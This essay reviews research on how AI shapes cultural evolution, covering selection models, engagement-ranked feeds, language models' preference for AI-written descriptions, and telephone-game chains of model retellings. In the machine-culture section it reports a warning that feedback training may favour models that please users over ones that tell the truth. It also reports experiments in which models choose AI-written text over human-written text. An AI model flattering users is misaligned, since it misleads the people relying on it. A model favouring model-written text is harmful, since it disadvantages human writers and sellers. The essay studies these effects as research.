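# How AI systems could drive the selection of ideas and culture

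## What does it mean for ideas to be selected, and where does AI come in?

Cultural evolution studies how ideas, habits, styles and values change in a population, and why some spread while others disappear. Its basic unit is the *cultural variant*, one version of an idea, practice, style, story or value that people can copy and that competes with other versions. Two spellings of a word are variants, and so are two ways of greeting a stranger. For most of history, only people made variants and passed them on. AI systems now make and pass on some variants too, and they choose many of the ones people see.

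Jan Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* uses recipes for Black Forest cake as an example. Many versions exist, and one may spread further because it tastes better, uses local ingredients or, now that people post pictures of their food, photographs well. Kulveit also points to limits that people rarely notice because they have never seen a recipe outside them. No cake recipe is millions of words long, uses the formalism of quantum field theory, or kills the cook. A recipe that long would be too hard to pass on, and one that killed cooks would lose the people who might have taught it to others. Nobody had to set these limits, because recipes have always depended on human memory, attention and living bodies to spread.

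The recipes have everything an evolutionary process needs. They differ from one another, which is *variation*. They pass from one cook to the next, with or without changes, which is *transmission*. Some become more common because people copy, keep or show them more often, which is *selection*. A person or AI system that holds a variant and can pass it on is a *host*. "Fitter" means only "leaves more copies", so a chain letter that threatens its readers with bad luck can be very fit.

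### How people choose what to copy

People sometimes copy a variant for its own qualities, such as a word that is easy to say or a knot that holds. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (2014) calls this content bias and gives ease of learning and ease of use as examples. At other times people copy a variant because of who holds it, as when a beginner copies the champion or the most respected person in the village. This is called prestige bias. The beginner doesn't have to find out what makes a champion, but ends up copying the champion's superstitions too.

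People also copy whatever most others do. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, shows how much difference this can make with a model of tourists who know nothing about the local restaurants. A newcomer picks restaurant *i* with probability

p_i = (n_i + 1)^α / Σ_j (n_j + 1)^α

where n_i is the number of guests already there, the added 1 gives an empty restaurant some chance, and α measures how strongly newcomers follow the crowd. Take two restaurants with nine guests and four. At α = 1, which amounts to copying a random person, the fuller one draws the newcomer with probability 10/15, or 67%. At α = 2 the figure is 100/125, or 80%. Jansson simulated five restaurants, with one new guest at each step and a small chance that any seated guest would leave. At α = 1 the lead changed hands over the evening. With α above 1, a *conformity bias*, one restaurant came to dominate, although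 nobody in the model had any information about the food.

Jansson recounts a similar result with real listeners. In an experiment by Salganik and colleagues (2006), people chose among unfamiliar songs, either alone or after seeing what others had picked. When people could see others' choices, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict. So a variant's popularity is weak evidence of its quality.

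Even when people have no preference among variants, the variants' shares change by chance, which is called *drift*. *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* (2019) notes that if nobody invents anything new, drift alone eventually leaves a population with a single variant. Researchers have used drift to explain the spread of baby names, pottery decorations and dog breeds. They treat it as the null hypothesis, meaning that one should check whether chance could explain a variant's success before crediting it with an advantage. *Unbiased Cultural Transmission in Time-Averaged Archaeological Assemblages* (2012) points out that drift occurs in every finite population where copying involves chance, even when strong preferences are also driving selection.

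### The arithmetic of selection

Let *p* be the share of people who hold a variant, *w* the average number of copies that each holder leaves in the next round of copying, and *w̄* the same average over the whole population. The share in the next round is then

p' = p·w/w̄

Suppose that 1% of people hold the variant, and that each of them leaves 1.1 copies while everybody else leaves 1, a copying advantage of 10%. The population average is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so after one round the variant's share is 0.011/1.001, or about 1.1%. Hardly anyone would notice the change. But the ratio of holders to non-holders, which starts at 1 to 99, grows by a factor of 1.1 every round, so holders become the majority in round 49. The share is 2.6% after 10 rounds, 9.9% after 25, 51.9% after 49, and more than 99% after 97.

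How long this takes depends on the length of a round. The 49 rounds take about four years if people copy once a month and seven weeks if they copy daily, even though the variant is equally attractive in both cases. Even a 1% advantage is enough for the same climb, but it takes 462 rounds, which is more than 38 years of monthly copying or about 15 months of daily copying.

How fast culture changes also depends on who learns from whom. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) reports models by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in which culture changes slowly when each person teaches one or a few others, and faster when one person can teach many. Culture that passes mainly from parents to children stays nearly static. A chatbot with millions of users is an extreme case of one teacher reaching many people.

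The rule ignores luck, which matters most while a variant is rare. If only one person holds the variant, and the number of copies each holder leaves varies at random around an average of 1.1 (a Poisson distribution, the usual choice), the variant still has a more than four-in-five chance of dying out. The rule can also mislead when *w* depends on how common the variant already is. If we add Jansson's conformity bias at α = 2 to the 10% advantage, in a large population with two variants, the ratio of holders to non-holders in the next round is 1.1 times the *square* of the present ratio. A variant at 1% falls to about 0.01% in one round, and it can grow only if it starts above roughly 48%. A population that copies its majority can therefore keep out a variant that its members would otherwise prefer.

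The last omission is the most important one here. The rule assumes that copies are faithful, and copies of ideas often differ from their originals. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, deals with both cases. El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, proposed it as a framework for culture because the field had no agreed formal definition of selection or fitness. Collins, in *Doing cultural evolution right*, explains its two parts in words. One part is the covariance between a trait and relative fitness, which is large when variants with more of the trait leave many more copies than the rest. The other is the change that happens in transmission, weighted by fitness, so that alterations to much-copied variants count for more. In symbols:

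Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here *z* is any measurable property of a variant, and *z̄* is its average in the population. *Δz* is the difference in *z* between a variant and the copies people make of it, and E is an average over the current holders.

In the cake example, suppose half the cooks in a town use 100 g of sugar and half use 200 g, so the average is 150 g. People prefer the sweeter cake, and new cooks copy its recipe three times as often as the other. If they copied faithfully, the average would rise to 175 g, and selection would account for the whole 25 g increase. But suppose each new cook also shifts the amount halfway towards 120 g, because 120 g feels right for a cake. The 100 g recipe then becomes 110 g, the 200 g recipe becomes 160 g, and the new average is 147.5 g. Selection added 25 g and transmission removed 27.5 g, so the cakes became slightly less sweet even though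 cooks favoured the sweeter recipe. Somebody who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that cooks favoured the less sweet one.

If *z* is 1 for holders of a variant and 0 for everyone else, and copying changes nothing, the second term is zero and the first reduces to the selection rule, p(w − w̄)/w̄.

### Copied or rebuilt?

In the cake example, 120 g is a *cultural attractor*, a form towards which variants tend to change as people repeatedly retell or reconstruct them. The idea comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber and is the basis of the main objection to a Darwinian account of culture. Genes replicate with very few errors, so small differences in the number of offspring can add up over many generations. Ideas are seldom copied so accurately. Someone who retells a joke keeps the point but rewords it, and whatever they add comes from their own memory and expectations. If people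 tend to reconstruct ideas in similar ways, their versions will end up alike even if no one preferred one version to another, and selection would explain little of that similarity.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) discusses Sperber's theory alongside two others. Memetics, which goes back to Richard Dawkins, treats ideas as replicators in their own right. The field's "standard model" also makes selection central, but explains it by how people learn from one another, such as through the prestige and conformity biases above. The objection applies most strongly to memetics because it relies most on the analogy between ideas and genes.

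Experiments support the idea of attractors. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes studies by Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola in which large groups had to invent shared categories for unfamiliar things. Separate groups arrived at strikingly similar systems although their members differed a good deal, and even weak biases in judgement were enough to predict where a group would end up. These results show that attraction can be strong, but they don't quite isolate it, because people who settle on a shared language also adopt one another's labels, so some selection is probably going on too. In *Cultural Selection*, Lewens (2024) argues that selection is not necessary to explain how practices become well adapted, and builds hybrid explanations that draw on theories of both selection and attraction. He also gives weight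 to human agency, since people can improve a practice on purpose.

Jansson adds that the unit of selection is itself hard to define. Ripped jeans once suggested poverty, then punk, then ordinary fashion, while the torn cloth stayed the same. Each time, people copied what the jeans were associated with. The fitness of the jeans depended on what else wearers and onlookers believed, so a single fixed *w* for "ripped jeans" would mean very little over that period.

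The title of a paper by Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, sums up the dispute, and the question can be answered in degrees. In *Hanging On To The Edges*, Nettle (2017) thinks that cultural cases vary widely in how closely they resemble the genetic one, and that this seriously weakens hopes of a unified theory. A reposted video is copied about as faithfully as a gene, while a rumour is copied much less faithfully.

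A more modest account than Darwinism about ideas survives, and it is still useful. The Price equation doesn't require faithful copying, only that we can link later versions of an idea to earlier ones, and it has separate terms for selection and reconstruction. But the spread of a variant doesn't prove that anyone selected it, since many people may have reconstructed it independently. The links can also be hard to draw when someone assembles an idea from dozens of half-remembered sources, and Lewens argues that the way culture reproduces creates problems for highly formal treatments of selection. Tracing an idea's sources is even harder when it comes from a language model trained on hundreds of billions of words.

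### Machine culture

In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues define "machine culture" as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argue that AI systems now take part in cultural variation, transmission and selection.

Their clearest case of variation is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. Professional players' decisions barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then improved sharply. Imitation explains only part of the improvement, because players also began to make moves that differed from both earlier human play and AlphaGo's. But this kind of change is unusually easy to measure in Go, because a stronger program can grade every move in seventy years of games. No comparable standard exists for songs, manners or political beliefs.

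The main example for transmission is the large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own. People learn from LLMs as they might from a book or a teacher. Brinkmann and colleagues expect this to help preserve knowledge, and they mention attempts to revive dying languages. They also see a danger for communities with little training text about them. If a model represents such a community poorly, each correction it makes to the community's writing may remove some of what is distinctive about it.

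Machines select ideas mostly through recommender systems, software that ranks or filters what each user sees. Some of these systems work like the copying biases described earlier. Filtering for items similar to those a user enjoyed before resembles a content bias, and ranking by popularity has roughly the same effect as a conformity bias. X's "who to follow" feature gave the largest benefit to users who were already the most popular. Companies usually tune recommender systems for engagement, and experiments test which ideas benefit from that.

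People in turn select among machines. They choose the chatbot that is cheaper or more helpful, and they rate a model's answers so that developers can train it to give more answers like the ones raters prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that this selection may favour machines that please their users over machines that tell them the truth. They also describe competition between machines and people over who does a given piece of cultural work.

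The two terms of the Price equation help separate these roles. A recommender that shows one video to a million people and another to a hundred changes how many copies each leaves but not the videos themselves, so its direct effect belongs in the selection term. When a chatbot summarises an article or rewrites a letter, it changes the text, and that change belongs in the transmission term, which retelling experiments with language models are designed to measure. The division is not exact in practice. Video makers learn which videos rank well and change what they produce, so a recommender also affects which variants come into existence.

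Reviews from 2026 keep the framework largely unchanged. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) restates it and treats training on human feedback as a form of cultural selection that acts on AI. Its open questions include how algorithmic curation affects a culture's diversity and how people's preferences shape machine behaviour. Leibo and Rahwan co-wrote both this paper and *Machine culture*, so its support is not fully independent. *Technohybridism* (2026) applies the framework to word meanings, treating machines as a new source of variants that people and institutions select among.

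Guilbeault and colleagues also accept the framework, and agree with a growing group of researchers who compare large models to the printing press or the market more than to a human mind. They add that the models researchers use to measure a culture are the same ones companies now deploy to write and persuade within it. They conclude that as measurements of a culture's current state get better, forecasts of its future will get worse, and they "playfully" call this an uncertainty principle. The worry is reasonable, but the principle is only an analogy to physics, not a law with known quantities.

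Measurement is also the framework's weakest point. Brinkmann and colleagues present their list of likely effects as tentative conjectures, and they count measuring how much cultural change is due to algorithms among the major open problems. Writing, markets, schools and newspapers shaped culture long before recommender systems existed, so there is no untouched culture to compare with. Research on "filter bubbles", the idea that algorithms seal users in with opinions they already hold, ran into this problem. Early work treated the algorithm as the decisive force. Later studies of social media feeds and search engines found that users' own choices also played a part, and since the algorithms learn from those choices, it is difficult to separate the two influences.

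## Which ideas do AI systems favour when they choose what is seen?

Social media users can read only a tiny part of what others post. On Twitter, now called X, people write about 400 million posts a day and each user reads a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Software narrows the posts down in stages. It removes clearly illegal material, collects candidate posts for each user, and ranks them into a timeline with advertisements in between. Because advertising pays for the platforms, the companies want people to keep scrolling. That aim is too broad to settle which of two posts should come first, so the software predicts something narrower, *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time.

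### How clicks become a ranking

The software keeps a record of what users did with earlier posts. Engineers train a model on that record to estimate how likely a given user is to react to a new post in each of several ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, write Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They included replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A formula then combines the predictions. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum,

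score = Σ_k v_k · P_k

where P_k is the predicted probability that the user takes action *k*, and v_k is the weight the company gives that action.

How a feed ranks posts depends heavily on the weight it gives each predicted reaction. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh et al., 2026) reports that code Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. For example, a user might have a 10% chance of liking a joke and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking a provocative political post and a 2% chance of replying to that. If a like counts 1 and a reply 27, the joke scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the political post scores 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. The political post ranks higher even though the user is less than half as likely to like it, and this can happen without anyone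 at the company favouring arguments over jokes.

A post that ranks higher reaches more people who might repeat it, which raises its *w* in the selection rule. People who post to gain an audience can also imitate whatever did well, and if enough of them do, the ranking also changes what users would see in an unranked feed. Milli and colleagues raise this as a possible long-run effect, but their data come from a single period and could not show it.

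Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms rank posts using both engagement and predictions of how users would answer survey questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" Users click on posts far more often than they answer surveys, so engagement still dominates the ranking.

### Did users want what the ranking chose?

For years the evidence that such rankings favour hostility was indirect. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that posts about the opposing political side drew more engagement on Facebook and Twitter. They called the result correlational and could not tell what the platforms' algorithms contributed. For example, a person who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

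Milli and colleagues designed their audit to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged what the author seemed to feel, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

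Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards a political out-group (0.24). A shift of 0.24 standard deviations is modest, moving the average from the 50th percentile to about the 59th on a measure that follows a bell curve. Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08).

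Participants slightly preferred the ranked selection over all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the newest-first selection, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore kept people on the site with political tweets they said they would rather not see, but there was little sign of such a conflict between time spent and stated preference across the feed as a whole.

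The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and partisanship. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People who get the tweets they want may therefore see fewer tweets from opponents but just as many attacks on them. The pool was small, and the engagement ranking had supplied about half of it, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil posts from opponents that users would welcome.

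A newer audit examined values instead of moods. Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A language model then labelled the values each post expressed, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19. The ranking tended to promote posts stressing tradition, rules and the security of society, and to demote posts stressing caring, concern for everyone and the protection of nature. The accounts that users followed matched their own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the ranking promoted among posts from those accounts were slightly negatively correlated with the users' own, at −0.15. The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication.

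Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values (−0.07), perhaps because they were arguing. If so, a formula that weights replies heavily would show them more posts to argue with. This explanation is plausible, but there is little data to support it. The data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of these, as they did of engagement generally, there were about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say a causal test is still needed.

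### What changes when someone else ranks the feed

An audit compares what two feeds contain, but further work is needed to establish whether the difference affects readers over time. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this on X, run without the company's help. The team's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describes the method. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed and reordered it within seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as opposition to bipartisanship or support for political violence, and the researchers treated a post with at least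 four as polarising.

The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved polarising posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added more of them. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered those of the treatment groups for seven. Afterwards, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer polarising posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Northeastern University's account of the published paper also gives a change of about two degrees in each direction.

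Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes of about two degrees with roughly three years of growth in American partisan hostility, though both confidence intervals come close to zero. Anger and sadness, measured by short surveys inside the feed, moved by about four or five points on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment showed no significant difference in emotions. One group saw 91% fewer polarising posts than its controls and the other saw 23% more, yet warmth moved by nearly the same amount in both. Chance could account for that, or the extra posts could have had an unusually strong effect because the researchers picked ones that matched the user's own politics. It would be unwise to calculate an effect per post from these numbers.

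The experiment is also some evidence against the idea that hostile posts spread because they are engaging. Neither change had a significant effect on likes, reposts or time spent. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarising political posts drew no more than moderate ones. About a third of the political posts in participants' feeds counted as polarising, so a ranking could spread hostility just by promoting political posts. By contrast, the audit by Milli and colleagues found that political tweets chosen by the ranking were much angrier than those in a newest-first feed. The two studies measured different things in different years, which may be why their results don't fully agree.

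Other large experiments found no effect on attitudes. Milli and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Guess and colleagues altered the ranking of Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant change in partisan hostility two weeks to three months later. They also report that the worry that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme channels weakened after later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

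Those null results don't settle whether ranking affects culture as a whole. An experiment that changes only some users' feeds gives authors no reason to write differently, because everyone else's feed stays the same. People also tend to follow accounts that the ranking shows them, so a newest-first feed drawn from those accounts already reflects some of the ranking's influence. Comparing a ranked feed with a newest-first one may therefore understate that influence.

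### When language models do the choosing

A feed ranks items by predicted human reactions, whereas a language model that recommends a product works from the text of the descriptions. Its choice can therefore depend on a style of writing that no human buyer cares about. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI–AI bias*, using a design from studies of job discrimination in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names.

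They took 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item had a description by a person, and five language models wrote others. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from the title and that list. The same five models then acted as choosers. They saw the human and AI descriptions of one item side by side, in both orders, and had to recommend a product to buy, a paper to include in a literature review or a film to purchase. Thirteen research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what. Laurito and colleagues report how often each group picked the item with the AI-written description:

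| Item | GPT-4's text, human choosers | GPT-4's text, AI choosers | GPT-3.5's text, human choosers | GPT-3.5's text, AI choosers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The human column matters because AI-written text might simply be better. For papers and films it may be, since people also picked GPT-4's version more often than not, and the models' stronger preference could partly reflect quality. Products provide the best evidence of bias, because most people chose the human text while the models overwhelmingly chose the AI text. The human baseline is weak, with only six assistants per type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may choose differently. Even then, the effect wasn't universal. In *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and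 colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, the smallest model tested, Qwen1.5-4B, picked the AI text only 50% to 56% of the time.

Models also tend to pick whichever text comes first. Showing each pair in both orders prevents this tendency from favouring either side, but it still pulls the results towards 50% and can hide a real preference. For example, if a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the AI text in 90% of the remaining cases, it will pick the AI text only 58% of the time overall.

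In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the same data to test whether each model favours its own writing. For each type of item, five models each judged text written by all five, giving 25 combinations, five of which had a model judging its own text. For products, models picked their own text over the human one 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would almost certainly have detected a true advantage of five points, but might have missed a smaller one. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. The re-analysis is a single-author preprint, but its rebuilt figures match the published ones in every cell.

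A taste shared by all models would push culture in one direction, because writers who aim at AI readers could use the same style for all of them. If each model favoured its own prose instead, a text written to please one would do worse with the others, and the pressures would partly cancel. The taste may also have more to do with style than with authorship, in which case a person could presumably learn to write in the favoured style. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

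Search raises a related problem, *source bias*, in which a system favours a text because of who or what wrote it. Żatuchin re-examines a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which four models answered questions using two passages, one found by a retrieval system and one written by a model. The models favoured the model-written passage, and did so more strongly when it was their own (0.60 against 0.45 on the study's measure of bias). But a model's own passage contains the answer it would have given anyway, so the result mixes a preference for AI text with a tendency to repeat the same answer. The experiment also starts after retrieval, so it doesn't show which pages a search engine would pick out of millions. The paper-choice experiment is similarly limited as evidence about AI reviewers, because choosing between two abstracts of the same paper is much simpler than judging whether research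 is sound.

### From a preference to a change in culture

Laurito and colleagues warn that sellers who write their own descriptions could lose business wherever buyers rely on AI assistants, and would have to pay for a model to keep up. They call this a "gate tax". Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many buyers that would take. Let *a* be the share of purchases that people leave to an assistant. Against an identical product with a human-written description, one with a GPT-4 description wins a share of

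0.89a + 0.36(1 − a)

which passes one half when *a* is about 0.26. Once assistants make slightly more than a quarter of purchases, a seller does better with the AI text even though most human buyers would choose the other. With GPT-3.5's descriptions the threshold is about 57%. Papers and films with GPT-4 descriptions have no threshold, because people in the experiment already chose them more often than not. AI writing could spread there without any AI choosers, who would only speed it up.

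The estimate assumes that products differ only in their descriptions. Real products also differ in price, reviews and brand, which should make wording count for less. People and companies also adapt. Han and colleagues point out that people may change what they present to an algorithm that classifies them, and that its owners may then have to retrain it. A shop could reduce every description to a plain list of features before an assistant reads it, which would remove most of the advantage of writing in the style a model tends to select.

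Similar doubts apply to feeds. Suppose that one post in ten is hostile and that the ranking gives hostile posts 20% more views. If users imitated posts in proportion to their views, most posts would be hostile by the 13th round of copying. If 20% more views led to only 2% more imitation, reaching a majority would take 111 rounds, and if users disliked hostility enough to cancel that small advantage, hostile posts would never become the majority. The audits measured what people saw and how they reacted, but not how much additional views increase imitation. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much their participants posted, but a week is too short to learn what users would write after years under the same ranking.

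## What happens to ideas when language models pass them to one another?

When one language model rewrites a text and another works from the new version, small changes can add up. Researchers study this with a *transmission chain*, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. The first participant reads a text and retells it, and each later participant reads and retells only the previous participant's version. Psychologists have run such chains with people since Frederic Bartlett's experiments of 1932. Chains of three people are standard, according to *From Storytelling to Facebook*, because researchers consider three retellings enough to show which kinds of content people favour.

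Each text in a chain is copied exactly once, so no text can outcompete another. The selection term in the Price equation is therefore zero, and all the change comes from transmission. But the details within a text do compete, as when a summary keeps a love affair and drops the weather. Whether a chain shows selection therefore depends on whether one counts texts or details as the variants.

### ChatGPT retells a story

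In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) took stories that psychologists had already tested on people and asked ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version) to summarise each one and make it shorter. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, for three steps in all. They ran five chains in each of five experiments.

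In every experiment, ChatGPT favored the same kind of detail that people had. It kept details that fitted gender stereotypes at a rate about 6 percentage points higher than details that broke them. The gap was about 12 points between negative and positive events, and about 32 points between social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, and non-social information. ChatGPT also usually turned ambiguous details into negative ones. A man who "takes an old woman's bag" could be helping her or robbing her, and the retellings tended to make him a thief.

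The largest effect, about 52 points, was for warnings of danger in a report on a product. But the story in that experiment was about a friend who wanted to buy the product, and it is sensible to warn such a friend that running shoes can sprain your ankle. Acerbi and Stubbersfield similarly write that a bias in their sense is neither good nor bad in itself, and that attention to threats may be useful.

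They trace ChatGPT's biases to its training text, which people with the same biases wrote and passed on. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* further concludes that if a model trained on the internet has these biases, they must operate in ordinary culture and not only in laboratories. That is reasonable, though ChatGPT's biases did not match people's exactly. In the original study of stereotypes, people at the start of a chain favoured details that broke the stereotype, and only people later in the chain favoured details that fit it. ChatGPT favoured details that fit the stereotype from the first step.

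Most of the change came in that first step, after which the story stayed broadly the same. Acerbi and Stubbersfield concluded that one summary is enough to bring out these biases, without a chain. They also expected that other instructions, such as asking the model to make the story funny, might produce more change in later steps.

### Where a long chain settles

A text can end up far from where any single retelling would suggest. Suppose a story has two versions, A and B, and that a retelling turns A into B 10% of the time and B into A 2% of the time. If a_n is the share of chains that carry A after *n* retellings, then

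a_(n+1) = 0.9·a_n + 0.02·(1 − a_n) = 0.02 + 0.88·a_n

The share stops changing when as many chains leave A as enter it, which happens at 0.02/0.12, or one sixth. Each retelling closes 12% of the remaining distance to that point, so

a_n = 1/6 + (a_0 − 1/6)·0.88^n

If every chain starts with A, 90% still have it after one retelling, 40% after ten and 18% after thirty. If no chain starts with A, 12% have it after ten. Both shares approach one sixth as the retellings continue, so the starting version eventually makes almost no difference.

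The share at which A settles depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If changes were ten times rarer, at 1% and 0.2%, A would still settle at one sixth, but its share would take 106 retellings instead of ten to fall to 40%. Someone who tested a single retelling would find that it preserved A 99% of the time and might reasonably call the model faithful. Individual chains keep switching between A and B even after the overall share settles. At the original rates of 10% and 2%, a chain stays in A for an average of ten retellings and in B for fifty.

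Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, applied the same reasoning to properties that vary by degree, such as how positive a text is. For each kind of chain they fitted a straight line that predicts the property at the end from its value at the start:

final = I + s·initial

If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeatedly feeding the result back in leads to a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call the position of the attractor. Its strength is 1 − *s*. A strength of 1 means the end of the chain doesn't depend on the start. In the two-state example, a single retelling has *I* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.88, which gives a position of one sixth and a strength of 0.12. Over ten retellings, the position is the same but the strength is 0.72, so strengths are comparable only between chains of equal length.

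Perez and colleagues started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts. They ran five chains of 50 retellings for each combination of text, model and instruction, for a total of 1,800 chains. Each chain used one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B or Mixtral-8x7B. The three instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it for a new text, and to continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, length and difficulty (the years of schooling a reader would need).

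In most cases the final texts differed significantly from the texts after one retelling. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing and had the strongest attractors, the levels that texts drift toward when retold repeatedly. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral made them longer. In one comparison, Mistral's texts were less toxic than the smaller Llama's after one retelling, but by the ninth the Llama texts were much less toxic. Developers mostly train and test models on single answers, so they could choose the wrong model for a job that involves many steps.

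Attraction was stronger when the task gave models more freedom. Texts converged most when models were told to continue the previous text, less when told to take inspiration from it, and least when told to rephrase it. Part of this difference must come from the tasks themselves, since a continuation only has to follow from the last text and doesn't have to preserve the original. But Perez and colleagues also found the same pattern when they varied only the amount of freedom within a task.

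A weakness of the method is that a straight line has at most one fixed point. With both Llama models, the positivity of the texts ended up in two clusters, and a single attractor position could fall between them, where there are few texts. The finding that every combination of model, task and property had an attractor is also weaker than it sounds, because it requires only that *s* stay below 1, so that differences between texts shrink at least a little.

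### What a hundred retellings remove

Toxicity and length are poor measures of whether a reader at the end of a chain would learn what the original writer meant. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed facts, doubts, arguments and emotions through chains of retellings. They ran 100 chains for each text, and each chain had 100 retellings. They used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told it each time to share "the important parts" of the message with the next AI agent.

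One of the texts was an invented 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. It contained 26 details that the researchers could check. After 100 retellings, an average of 8.8 remained, in about 50 words, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city always survived. Quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually vanished within three retellings. The instruction to share the important parts made some loss certain, but it doesn't explain why the cutting almost stopped at about nine details, when 100 rounds of cutting could have reduced the story to a headline.

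To test how expressions of confidence change, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their confidence scores began between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ended near 4.4. The average gap between the five more tentative versions and the five more confident ones shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, a strength of roughly 0.9 on the measure used by Perez and colleagues. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest, based on the library story, that claims become more certain as their qualifications drop out. The sweetener results complicate this conclusion, because the tentative versions became more confident but the certain ones became less so.

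The model preserved disagreement less well. A text on data privacy presented three points of view, each with drawbacks. By the end, fewer than one of the three was still recognisable on average, and only 59% of the texts mentioned a trade-off. The model increasingly wrote about frameworks and principles, often in numbered lists, instead of what "some people think". It did not often take a side. A reader would mostly learn that the issue has several components, and might not learn that people disagree about it.

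Ghafouri and Ferrara tested which arguments survive when language models pass on texts about housing and about a controversial campus speaker. They used earlier research on what people find persuasive to sort eight arguments, four on each issue, into strong and weak ones. When all four arguments on an issue were in the same text, the strong ones kept 25% of their key points and the weak ones 14%, while arguments for and against each proposal kept about equal shares. The argument that the speaker would harm the university's reputation kept 38% of its points when passed on alone but 15% alongside the others, whereas the free speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% alongside the others. Overall, sharing a text lowered the share of points kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and 3 for strong ones, but with only eight arguments that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

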